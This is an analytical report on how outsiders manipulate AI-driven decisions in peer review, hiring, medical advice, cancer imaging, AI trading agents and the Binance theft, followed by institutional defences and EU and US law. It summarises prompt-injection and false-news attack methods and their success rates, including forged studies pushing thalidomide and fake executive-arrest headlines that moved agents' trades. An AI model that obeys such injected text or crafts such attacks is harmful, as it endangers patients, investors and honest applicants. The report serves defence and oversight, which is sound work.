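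Nobody has shown that the instructions in these papers changed a decision, but experiments suggest that they could. Tomorrow's Publisher describes a study of simulated medical reviews in which hidden text raised the scores given by three AI systems. In some conditions, the systems went from recommending no papers for acceptance to recommending nearly all of them, and they also became worse at spotting scientific flaws.

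Authors can raise their scores from AI reviewers without hiding anything. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only a paper's abstract, with no change to the science, added an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The strongest version took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper. It succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI's original verdict was to reject. The reworded abstract is the textual equivalent of an adversarial example, and editors would struggle to ban the practice because it looks like normal editing. The survey *When AI reviews science* (2026) lists other visible tricks, including loading a paper with praise and keywords or overstating its conclusions.

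Even if a conference bans reviewers from using AI, manipulated papers can still reach a language model, because some reviewers ignore the ban. In 2026, the conference ICML randomly assigned some of its reviewers to either a ban or rules that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of those under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used a language model. The choice of rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions. This suggests that reviewers' use of AI did little to distort the results overall, but an average over thousands of mostly honest papers could hide a large effect on a few manipulated ones.

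Some conferences now use AI reviewers openly. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In their own experiments, King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If editors adopt AI reviews for that reason, authors will be certain that a model will read their papers.

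### Medical advice and cancer scans

In medicine, the person who manipulates the input is less likely to benefit from the decision than in hiring or peer review. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and chatbots, half of them under attack. The attacker tried to get the chatbot to recommend useless or dangerous treatments, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

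The main test used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each conversation had six turns. In the attacked conversations, a program changed the patient's message at the third turn before the model received it. The program added instructions that fitted the patient's condition for milder requests, and invented studies or treatment guidelines for most of the dangerous ones.

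The attack led the chatbots to give bad advice in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 normal ones. It succeeded every time against the two models from OpenAI and Google, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. By the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the bad advice persisted in 69.4% of the attacked conversations.

Lee and colleagues give a success rate of 91.7% (33 out of 36) for scenarios with extremely high potential harm. But they list five such scenarios, which makes 45 attacked conversations. They appear to have swapped this result with the result for the next category down, in which case the correct rate is 93.3% (42 out of 45).

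They then tried a similar attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five attempts per model are too few to compare the models, but enough to show that larger models were vulnerable too.

The simulated attacker had a strong position between the patient and the model. A malicious browser extension could occupy that position, but it could often also change the answer on the patient's screen without having to fool the model. The results matter more for attackers who can only influence what a model reads, for example through a record that a hospital imports.

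Medical images are one route for manipulated inputs, since hospitals often receive scans from outside. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four models images from 18 cancer patients, along with instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed the instructions in the image itself, in the preceding image or in the accompanying text.

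| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, these models missed so many cancers that no hospital should have relied on them. Very faint writing, which doctors would be least likely to notice, worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much less well on the Claude models.

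All the models in both medical studies have successors. The newest models resist hidden instructions much better in other tests, so crude versions of these attacks would probably succeed less often now. Invented studies may be harder to resist, because a model that gives medical advice is supposed to consider evidence.

A doctor can catch a recommendation to take thalidomide during pregnancy, but a patient using a chatbot at home may not. Goh and colleagues therefore recommend that a clinician approve any consequential action. For example, an AI system could draft a patient's discharge instructions and medication changes, but a clinician would have to approve them before they entered the record. Requiring approval gives less protection when a model wrongly classifies a scan as healthy, because there may be no action to approve. The hospital would also need a radiologist to look at the scan.

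### Honest applicants and people wrongly flagged

The people who lose most from manipulated rankings usually don't find out. A rejected applicant can't see that somebody else's hidden text pushed them below the cut-off, so they have little basis for a complaint or a legal claim. The employer may interview a worse candidate, but it has other chances to notice the mistake. At a conference with limited places, a sound paper may lose its place to a manipulated one.

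Detection can also harm honest applicants. If an employer ran the first detector on 100,000 résumés like those in the hireEZ study, the detector would flag about 1,030 people, roughly 140 of them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues found false alarms caused by decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers and footers. The second detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. An applicant could trigger either kind of error by choosing the wrong template, and automatic rejection would give them no chance to explain.

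An employer could choose to act only when both detectors flag a résumé. The researchers checked 100 such résumés and all were manipulated, so wrongful accusations should be rare. But by their figures, this rule would miss about 29% of the manipulated résumés that at least one detector flagged.

Suspicion could also fall unfairly on whole groups. In the matching product, the detector flagged 1.29% of résumés from Asia and 1.01% of those from North America. The researchers warn against using such differences to judge individuals. Almost 99% of the résumés from Asia were not flagged, so extra checks on applicants from Asia would mostly burden honest people.

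Employers can avoid many of these accusations by removing hidden text before they score a résumé. If the screening model receives only an image of the page, its input matches what a recruiter would see, so neither white keywords nor a stray watermark affects the score. Journals could treat manuscripts the same way, but this would not remove text in small but legible type, visible praise or careful rewording.

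For those, Baxi and colleagues suggest looking more closely at candidates near the cut-off. This works if people review a range at least as wide as the largest gain from manipulation. A recruiter who rechecks only the candidates just above and below the line would catch someone who had climbed one place, but would miss a weak candidate the model had moved from eighth to first.

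## How manipulation spreads through markets and payment systems

A false news report can affect everyone who trades on it, whereas a manipulated résumé usually affects one vacancy. On April 23, 2013, hackers from the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that the tweet appeared at 1:08 p.m. in New York. Within two minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%. The AP quickly said the report was false, and by 1:18 the Dow had recovered the whole loss.

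KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. Nobody stole that money, and investors who waited ten minutes lost nothing, but those who sold near the bottom did lose. Rappler reports that stop-loss orders, which sell shares automatically when the price drops to a set level, may have made the fall worse. Investors whose orders went through at the low price didn't get their shares back when the market recovered.

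It is unclear how much of this was the fault of software. Some trading programs already scanned the news in 2013, but The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* notes that human traders sold too, although odd capital letters in the tweet might have warned them. According to Rappler, one trader checked with a client who worked two blocks from the White House and could see that nothing was happening. A check like that can easily take two minutes, and by then the market had already hit bottom. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) quotes the media researcher Tero Karppi, who warned of "unpredictable consequences" when computers act on what spreads online faster than people can respond.

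### From one bad decision to many

The damage from an error depends on how many decisions it affects before somebody notices. If a loan officer believes a forged letter, the bank may lose £10,000. If an AI agent handles 200 applications an hour for loans of the same size, and half come from a fraud ring with a forged letter that always fools it, the bank lends the ring £1 million every hour. An employee who checks the totals once a day would notice far too late.

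How far the effects spread also depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. A bank can cancel a loan it has approved but not yet paid out, and a card company can often reverse a purchase. Nobody can normally reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer, so the victim can only hope that another company freezes the money as it moves on.

In markets, one firm's mistake changes the prices that other firms see. A fund that sells on false news lowers the price, which may trigger a second fund's stop-loss orders even if that fund never read the news. The effect is much larger if many firms make the same mistake at once, which is more likely if they rely on the same model or data.

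### Ten firms, ten models or one

Suppose ten firms use AI agents, and a criminal tries the same attack on all of them. The attack has a 5% chance of fooling any one firm's model, and each firm it fools loses £10 million. If the ten models are independent, the chance that exactly *k* firms are fooled is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* firms out of ten. If all ten share one model and react identically, the attack fools either all of them or none.

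| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per attack | £5 million | £5 million |
| Chance that at least one firm loses money | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that three or more do | 1.2% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten do | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

When ten firms share a model, the average loss is unchanged and incidents are rarer, but each incident costs the firms £100 million in total. If only one firm loses £10 million, the other nine can lend to it or take on its customers, but they are poorly placed to help if all ten lose that much on the same afternoon.

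Using different models gives less protection than the middle column suggests, because the same attack can work on several of them. In the 2025 prompt-injection competition, attacks that beat the most resistant model worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. If one percentage point of each firm's 5% failure rate comes from attacks that work on every model, all ten firms fail together about 1% of the time.

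Sharing a model can also make firms safer, because a large supplier can spend more on security than ten small ones and can repair the model for everybody at once. If that cuts the chance of a successful attack from 5% to 1%, the average loss falls from £5 million to £1 million, and each firm is better off. A regulator might still prefer the ten weaker models, because the shared one leaves a 1% chance that every firm fails together.

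### False news and AI trading agents

Ordinary investors can now let AI agents trade for them through brokers including Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Their October 2026 study, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how easily false news could change such an agent's trades, over about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks.

Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. It received prices, technical indicators and news, and had to buy, sell or hold according to a trend-following policy. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed what the agent did or how many shares it traded. When they reran the agent 150 times without an attack, its decision never changed, so random variation can't explain the results.

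False information succeeded 62% of the time, while direct commands, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, succeeded only 14% of the time. Excluding commands that tried to misuse tools this agent didn't have raises the second figure to 16%. Like the forged records in tests of office agents, false news gives the agent a reason to act that is valid under its policy.

Two reports of about 30 words each worked every time on all 15 stocks. One said that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. In a smaller test on a single stock, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. The agent seems to have relied on whether the report sounded like news. A filter that blocked reports with a named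 source and the word "breaking" would also block most real breaking news.

Success also depended on what the agent had been planning to do: a fake panel of technical indicators worked 91% of the time when it had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. Results varied by stock as well, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Agents with different holdings and plans may therefore react differently to the same post, so fewer would make the same trade at once.

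In most of these tests, the false item came at the end of the news, under a label marking it as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a label, so the researchers also put the 12 strongest attacks at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines.

| Model | Success when marked as adversarial | Success when blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
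| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Only Claude completely ignored the report when it was labelled as an attack, and even Claude changed its trades in nearly half the trials without the label. The other three models often traded on the report despite the label. Because the label and the position changed together, the test can't separate their effects.

A more capable model didn't solve the problem. In tests of five strong attacks with the label on, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time, about as often as the older GPT-4o. Today's best models might do better, but an agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether a chief executive was arrested last night, so it needs a second source.

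How the agents were arranged strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. In this part of the study, 75% of attacks on a single agent succeeded. The rate was 9% when three analyst agents reported to another agent that combined their views before a trader agent acted. It was 74% when three analyst agents debated the news with each other first, because the debate led them to accept the false report.

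### What happened to the money

Each simulated account held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. In a campaign of repeated false good news, each injection led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares, or 80% of what it could spend. Over two months, accounts under this attack ended up $1,309 richer on average than they otherwise would have, mostly because one of the six stocks rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost them $309 on average. The attacker chose whether the agent bought or sold, but the agent's gains and losses depended on how prices then moved. To profit, the attacker would have to place their own trades beforehand.

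Wang and Saxena replayed historical prices, which don't move when the agent trades, so their study doesn't contain a crash, despite its title. In a real market, a wave of selling lowers the price. That can set off more selling or attract buyers who think the shares are now cheap, and a replay can't show which effect is stronger.

It also can't show how many agents would read the same post. If 100,000 accounts of this size sold one stock in the same minute, their orders would total $1.6 billion. A stock that normally trades $12 billion over a six-and-a-half-hour day trades about $31 million a minute, so this would be roughly 50 times the usual flow, and the price would almost certainly drop. With 1,000 accounts, the orders would total $16 million and few people would notice. Wang and Saxena assume that thousands of agents follow nearly identical policies, but didn't measure this.

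The researchers also did not test the effect of a correction. Their false report worked every time, even among as many as 240 other headlines, but none of those headlines contradicted it. In 2013, the AP's denial ended the market's fall within minutes. An agent that reads news quickly would also read a denial quickly, and it might buy back the shares it had sold, but at whatever price was then available.

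### The Binance theft

Prices can recover after a false report, but a payment to a thief is usually not reversed. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

The operation began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then, the hackers had learned about his role and his colleagues, according to Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*.

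In September they approached a second engineer through a genuine job site. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how a supposed HR representative shared personal photos and videos to win his trust. In a later interview, they told him to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.

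On October 20 the hackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers, one belonging to the first engineer and the other to a third engineer who also worked on wallets. On the first engineer's new computer they found a token that let its holder install programs on Binance's servers.

Nine days later they logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to install their own program, and reached the wallet-signing service. This service approves transfers out of Binance's wallets by adding the cryptographic signatures a blockchain requires. The hackers apparently didn't need to steal the signing keys, because the service signed transfers for them. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, reported no evidence that any key had leaked.

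Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent the hackers 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and other wallets sent smaller amounts. Greig puts the first transfers at almost $400 million. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left as well. The remaining $4.5 billion, approximately, went through a different mechanism in about 50 transactions.

*Binance Hack*, an account on the cryptocurrency blog Onchain Diary, describes how hackers used the signing service to delegate control of a Binance wallet to their own program. Ethereum, a large blockchain, lets a wallet's owner delegate some control over it to a program. Binance had split the wallet's key among several parties to protect it from theft, so no single key could cancel the delegation, and staff had to invent a procedure while the thefts continued. By the blog's timeline, the last theft went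 through at 23:56 and Binance cancelled the delegation at 00:10, about four hours after the first transfer.

Over those four hours the hackers took an average of $27 million a minute, so a ten-minute delay cost about $270 million. A limit on total withdrawals might have helped more than a faster response. On November 1, when worried customers were pulling their money out, Binance paid out about $490 million an hour. A limit of $500 million an hour would have allowed those withdrawals and kept the theft to about $2 billion, provided it also applied to transfers made through delegated programs.

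Other companies helped to freeze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the hackers took, but Binance still has to recover that money. Greig reports that blockchain analysts estimate the hackers moved the rest through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds.

After the theft, Binance promised to cover all customers' losses from its own funds, but customers still withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). An exchange with less money could have survived the theft and then failed because of the withdrawals.

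### What the AI tool contributed

The hackers are known to have used the AI tool for only one step, getting from the second engineer's computer to two others. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) describes it as a springboard to the deployment token. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. The article later gives a more accurate account, in which they reached the wallets with stolen credentials and a malicious script.

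Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not any AI the hackers had. He argues that the other steps were conventional and did not require a model: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

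That fits the public record, with two reservations. The hackers may have used AI even for steps that don't require it, such as writing the recruiter's messages, but nobody has shown whether they did. More importantly, Binance hasn't explained what its tool did on October 20. The hackers may have tricked a model into running commands on colleagues' machines, which would make this the costliest known hijacking of an AI agent. Or the tool may have stored passwords or had remote access to staff computers, in which case the hackers could have done the same with any badly protected administration software. Binance says it has rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with either explanation.

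Stopping the hackers at the AI tool would have blocked the route they took, but they had been at work for months and might have found another way to the token. A strict limit at the signing service would have been more reliable, because it would have worked however they got in.

### Warnings from central banks

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, warned that AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve had warned of herding by AI agents in a speech two months earlier. The committee also warned that firms depend on a small number of AI suppliers and might not be able to switch quickly if one failed.

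In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the largest economies, found that many of its members were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked comparable data. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and called for AI-specific stress tests. Both bodies were describing what could happen, and neither reported that AI agents had already caused a market crisis.

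There is fairly strong evidence that firms share suppliers. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, the top three suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that British financial firms named, and 73% of the cloud providers. The survey found little evidence that firms let AI act alone, since only 2% of the AI uses they reported were fully autonomous. That figure is now two years old, and banks such as Allica have since begun to test lending decisions with no human involved.

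Wang and Saxena's results support the worry that agents will behave alike, because the same false headlines fooled models from three companies. A firm that switches supplier to avoid making the same mistakes as its competitors may therefore still make them. But the worst case also requires the agents to control a lot of money, hold similar positions and act before the false news is corrected. US exchanges halt all trading for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% before mid-afternoon, and they pause individual stocks after much faster moves. The 2013 fall of about 1% was too small to trigger a market-wide halt.

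The Binance theft is weak evidence of a systemic threat, despite its size. It hit one company, which could cover the loss, and other companies limited the damage by freezing funds. A signing service or payment agent shared by several firms would be more dangerous, because one stolen token could empty those firms' accounts in one evening.

On this evidence, sudden price swings and very large thefts from single firms are more likely than a lasting financial crisis. That judgement could change quickly as brokers and banks give agents more money to handle. Regulators could test it by asking firms how much money agents built on each model can move without human approval.

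## Preparing institutions for manipulated decisions

A hospital, bank or public agency that uses AI to make decisions should expect outsiders to manipulate some of them. Better models make manipulation rarer, but staff still need ways to notice it, stop it and undo what they can. Most of these methods are older than AI, and all of them require time or money.

### Checks, limits, delays, records and practice

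The most direct control is to check important facts against a source that the applicant can't influence. A bank can ask the tax authority for someone's income instead of relying on a payslip, and a benefits agency can look up a child in the birth register. This catches forged facts, which may fool even a model that ignores every hidden command. Phoning the employer on the number printed on the payslip isn't enough, because the forger may answer. If a check costs £5 and a bad loan loses £10,000, checking pays for itself when it stops more than one bad loan for every 2,000 checks. But checks slow down honest applicants, and those with unusual records, such as recent immigrants, may fail them.

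Limits on the number or value of decisions help contain attacks that depend on volume. Suppose a bank's agent has never lent more than £600,000 in a day. A daily limit of £700,000 caps the day's loss, however many forged applications arrive and however convincing they are, but it won't stop a fraud ring that takes £20,000 a day. The limit also turns away honest customers when demand is unusually high, and an attacker could use it up on purpose to block them. For hospitals, Goh and colleagues suggest giving essential services priority when an AI system is busy.

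A delay before an irreversible step gives an institution time to catch decisions that look normal individually but suspicious together. If a bank waits until the next morning to pay out approved loans, an overnight report may show that 40 of them are for staff of the same unknown employer, and the bank can still cancel them. The delay has to be longer than the institution's response time, which at Binance was about four hours. Customers dislike waiting, and in medicine a delay can do more harm than an attack. A hospital might hold a routine change of medication overnight, but not antibiotics for a patient with sepsis.

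Records let an institution work out how far an attack went, though they don't stop it. For each decision, staff need the file exactly as it arrived, everything in the model's context, the versions of the model and system prompt, the tool calls, and the name of anyone who approved the result. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute because it can hide the manipulation, as it did in Roy and colleagues' résumé tests. If staff find a forged credit report in one letter, they can search all stored letters for the same trick, remove the forged text and rerun the affected decisions. They should run each one several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance. Keeping these records also gives thieves more private documents to steal.

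Finally, staff will hesitate to switch off a suspect system if they can't work without it. If a loan officer needs half an hour per application, ten officers can handle 160 in an eight-hour day. Switching off an agent that normally handles 1,600 a day would leave nine-tenths of applicants waiting, so the bank has to decide in advance who goes first.

Staff also need to practise, because people lose skills they don't use. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a type of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Something else may have changed over the same period, but the result is a good reason to have doctors work regularly without AI, even though they lose its help on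 those days.

### Why reviewers miss manipulated decisions

Many institutions rely on a person to check the AI's decisions. That person may accept the machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were correct, which probably made the radiologists more trusting. Reviewers at a bank would be in a similar position, since most of the decisions they see are sound.

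People also miss problems when a machine fails to warn them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students responded correctly to 97% of certain events without an automated aid, but to only 59% when a usually reliable aid failed to announce those events. An employee who waits for software to flag suspicious applications may likewise stop checking the others.

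A bank can reduce this bias by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. That takes almost as long as working without AI, so the bank might do it only for a sample of cases. The bank can also measure reviewers' attention by slipping known forgeries into their work and counting how many they catch, though this takes some of their time. Neither method helps if a forgery is good enough to fool an attentive reviewer, who would need to check it against an independent source.

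### What Utah's reviews can detect

Utah is testing how far it can safely relax human review. The state can temporarily suspend one of its rules for a particular company, and it has let Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne creams to adults. The system uses facial photographs and medical information.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

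The state describes the stages differently. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI never misses a case it should have stopped. In the next stage, reviews are weekly, and in the last, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

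How much such reviews catch depends mainly on the number of decisions checked. If a share *p* of decisions is manipulated, and a reviewer recognises a manipulated decision with probability *d*, the chance of catching none in a random sample of *n* is

(1 − *p* × *d*)^*n*

The table assumes that 1% of decisions are manipulated. The last column uses a recognition rate of 20%, close to that of the least experienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong.

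| Decisions checked | Chance of catching none if reviewers recognise every case | Chance of catching none if they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 55% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

A clean result for Utah's first 100 patients would therefore be weak evidence that manipulation is rare. A clean result for the next 500 would be much better evidence, provided the physicians looked carefully. In the last stage, if the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, about 10 of them manipulated, and physicians checked 10% of the total, perfect reviewers would have a 95% chance of catching at least one manipulated prescription within three months. By then, patients would have received roughly 27 manipulated prescriptions that nobody had checked. An attack on a single patient's prescription would have a 90% chance of going unchecked.

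These figures assume that manipulation happens at a steady rate, but an attacker can wait until reviews loosen. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, makes the related criticism that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The 95% agreement rule could also hide manipulation, because an attacker could manipulate 1% of prescriptions without pushing disagreement above the permitted 5%. The state would have to examine individual disagreements as well as count them.

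Some manipulation would go undetected even if physicians checked every decision. If a patient hides a pregnancy, the physician reads the same false answer as the AI and is likely to agree with the AI's decision. In such cases, the pilot's narrow scope protects patients better than sampling does, because the AI can choose only from approved creams and an attacker can't make it prescribe opioids.

The stakes are higher in Utah's refill pilots, which cover medicines for chronic conditions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the first pilot, run by the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

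The state has since tightened its agreement with Doctronic. Originally, the AI could start sending refills without prior review once physicians had checked 250 in total. Now physicians must first check 250 in each group of medicines. If there were ten equal groups and 1% of refills in one group were manipulated, physicians would have checked about 25 refills in that group under the old rule, with a 78% chance of seeing no manipulated ones. Under the new rule, that chance would be 8%.

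Utah also requires a fallback. A company must report a critical failure, data breach or severe harm to a patient within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription. Outside auditors examine the decision logs and test the safeguards. This is a sound design, but it works only if someone notices the failure and the company has enough physicians to take over.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

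Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to resist manipulation. High-risk AI systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. High-risk systems include those that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits, and AI in many medical devices.

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has been published.

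| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (AI Act, Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers, and the institutions that use the systems | Same dates |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, probably the same dates |
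| Cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Model developers | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Since January 17, 2025 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, but a bank that keeps an old scoring system could remain exempt for years.

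Article 14 will require providers to design systems that people can override or stop, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 will require institutions to appoint trained overseers with the authority to act and to keep logs for at least six months, but nobody will have to measure how many bad decisions the overseers catch.

Sources disagree about when incident reporting starts. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73*, a page on an unofficial website, gives August 2, 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. The later dates are probably right in practice, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them don't apply yet. Providers will normally have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died. An institution that finds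 a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Under the AI Act, firms that already report under DORA would report only violations of fundamental rights.

DORA therefore matters more to an EU bank today. The bank has to test its continuity plans at least once a year, plan how it would leave an important technology supplier, and send a first report on a major incident within 24 hours of discovering it. But the law covers events that compromise the security of computer systems. If a forged payslip leads an AI agent that is working normally to approve a bad loan, that may count as ordinary fraud, which the bank wouldn't have to report under DORA even if the same forgery worked a thousand times.

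### The nearest US rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15. Banks must tell their federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. Hospitals must protect electronic health records from improper changes and plan how to keep working in an emergency. The law firm Benesch describes a 2024 federal rule on AI tools for clinical decisions, but the rule addresses discrimination rather than attacks. Federal agencies must meet minimum requirements for their own AI, though Ropes & Gray (2025), another law firm, says the current administration gives them more freedom in how they do so.

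State laws are changing quickly. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI decisions, then rewrote it in May 2026 before it took effect, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Utah's agreements are more specific than most of these laws, but each binds only one company and none can waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme.

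### Who is liable

In Utah, each prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence, and patients keep their right to sue. Companies must insure against harm from the AI or set aside their own money to cover it, and they can't broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. These rules make it easier for an injured patient to find someone to hold responsible. But in the last stage, the named physician may never have seen the prescription.

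In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defect and an outsider's attack together injure someone, the attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. So a patient harmed by a hijacked system could claim under it, but someone who was denied a job or a loan because of a manipulated ranking could not.

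A bank usually bears the loss from a bad loan, unless its contract makes the AI supplier pay, so it has good reason to look for forgeries that win approval. It loses much less when manipulation leads it to reject an honest applicant. EU data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but this right helps only those who suspect something is wrong.
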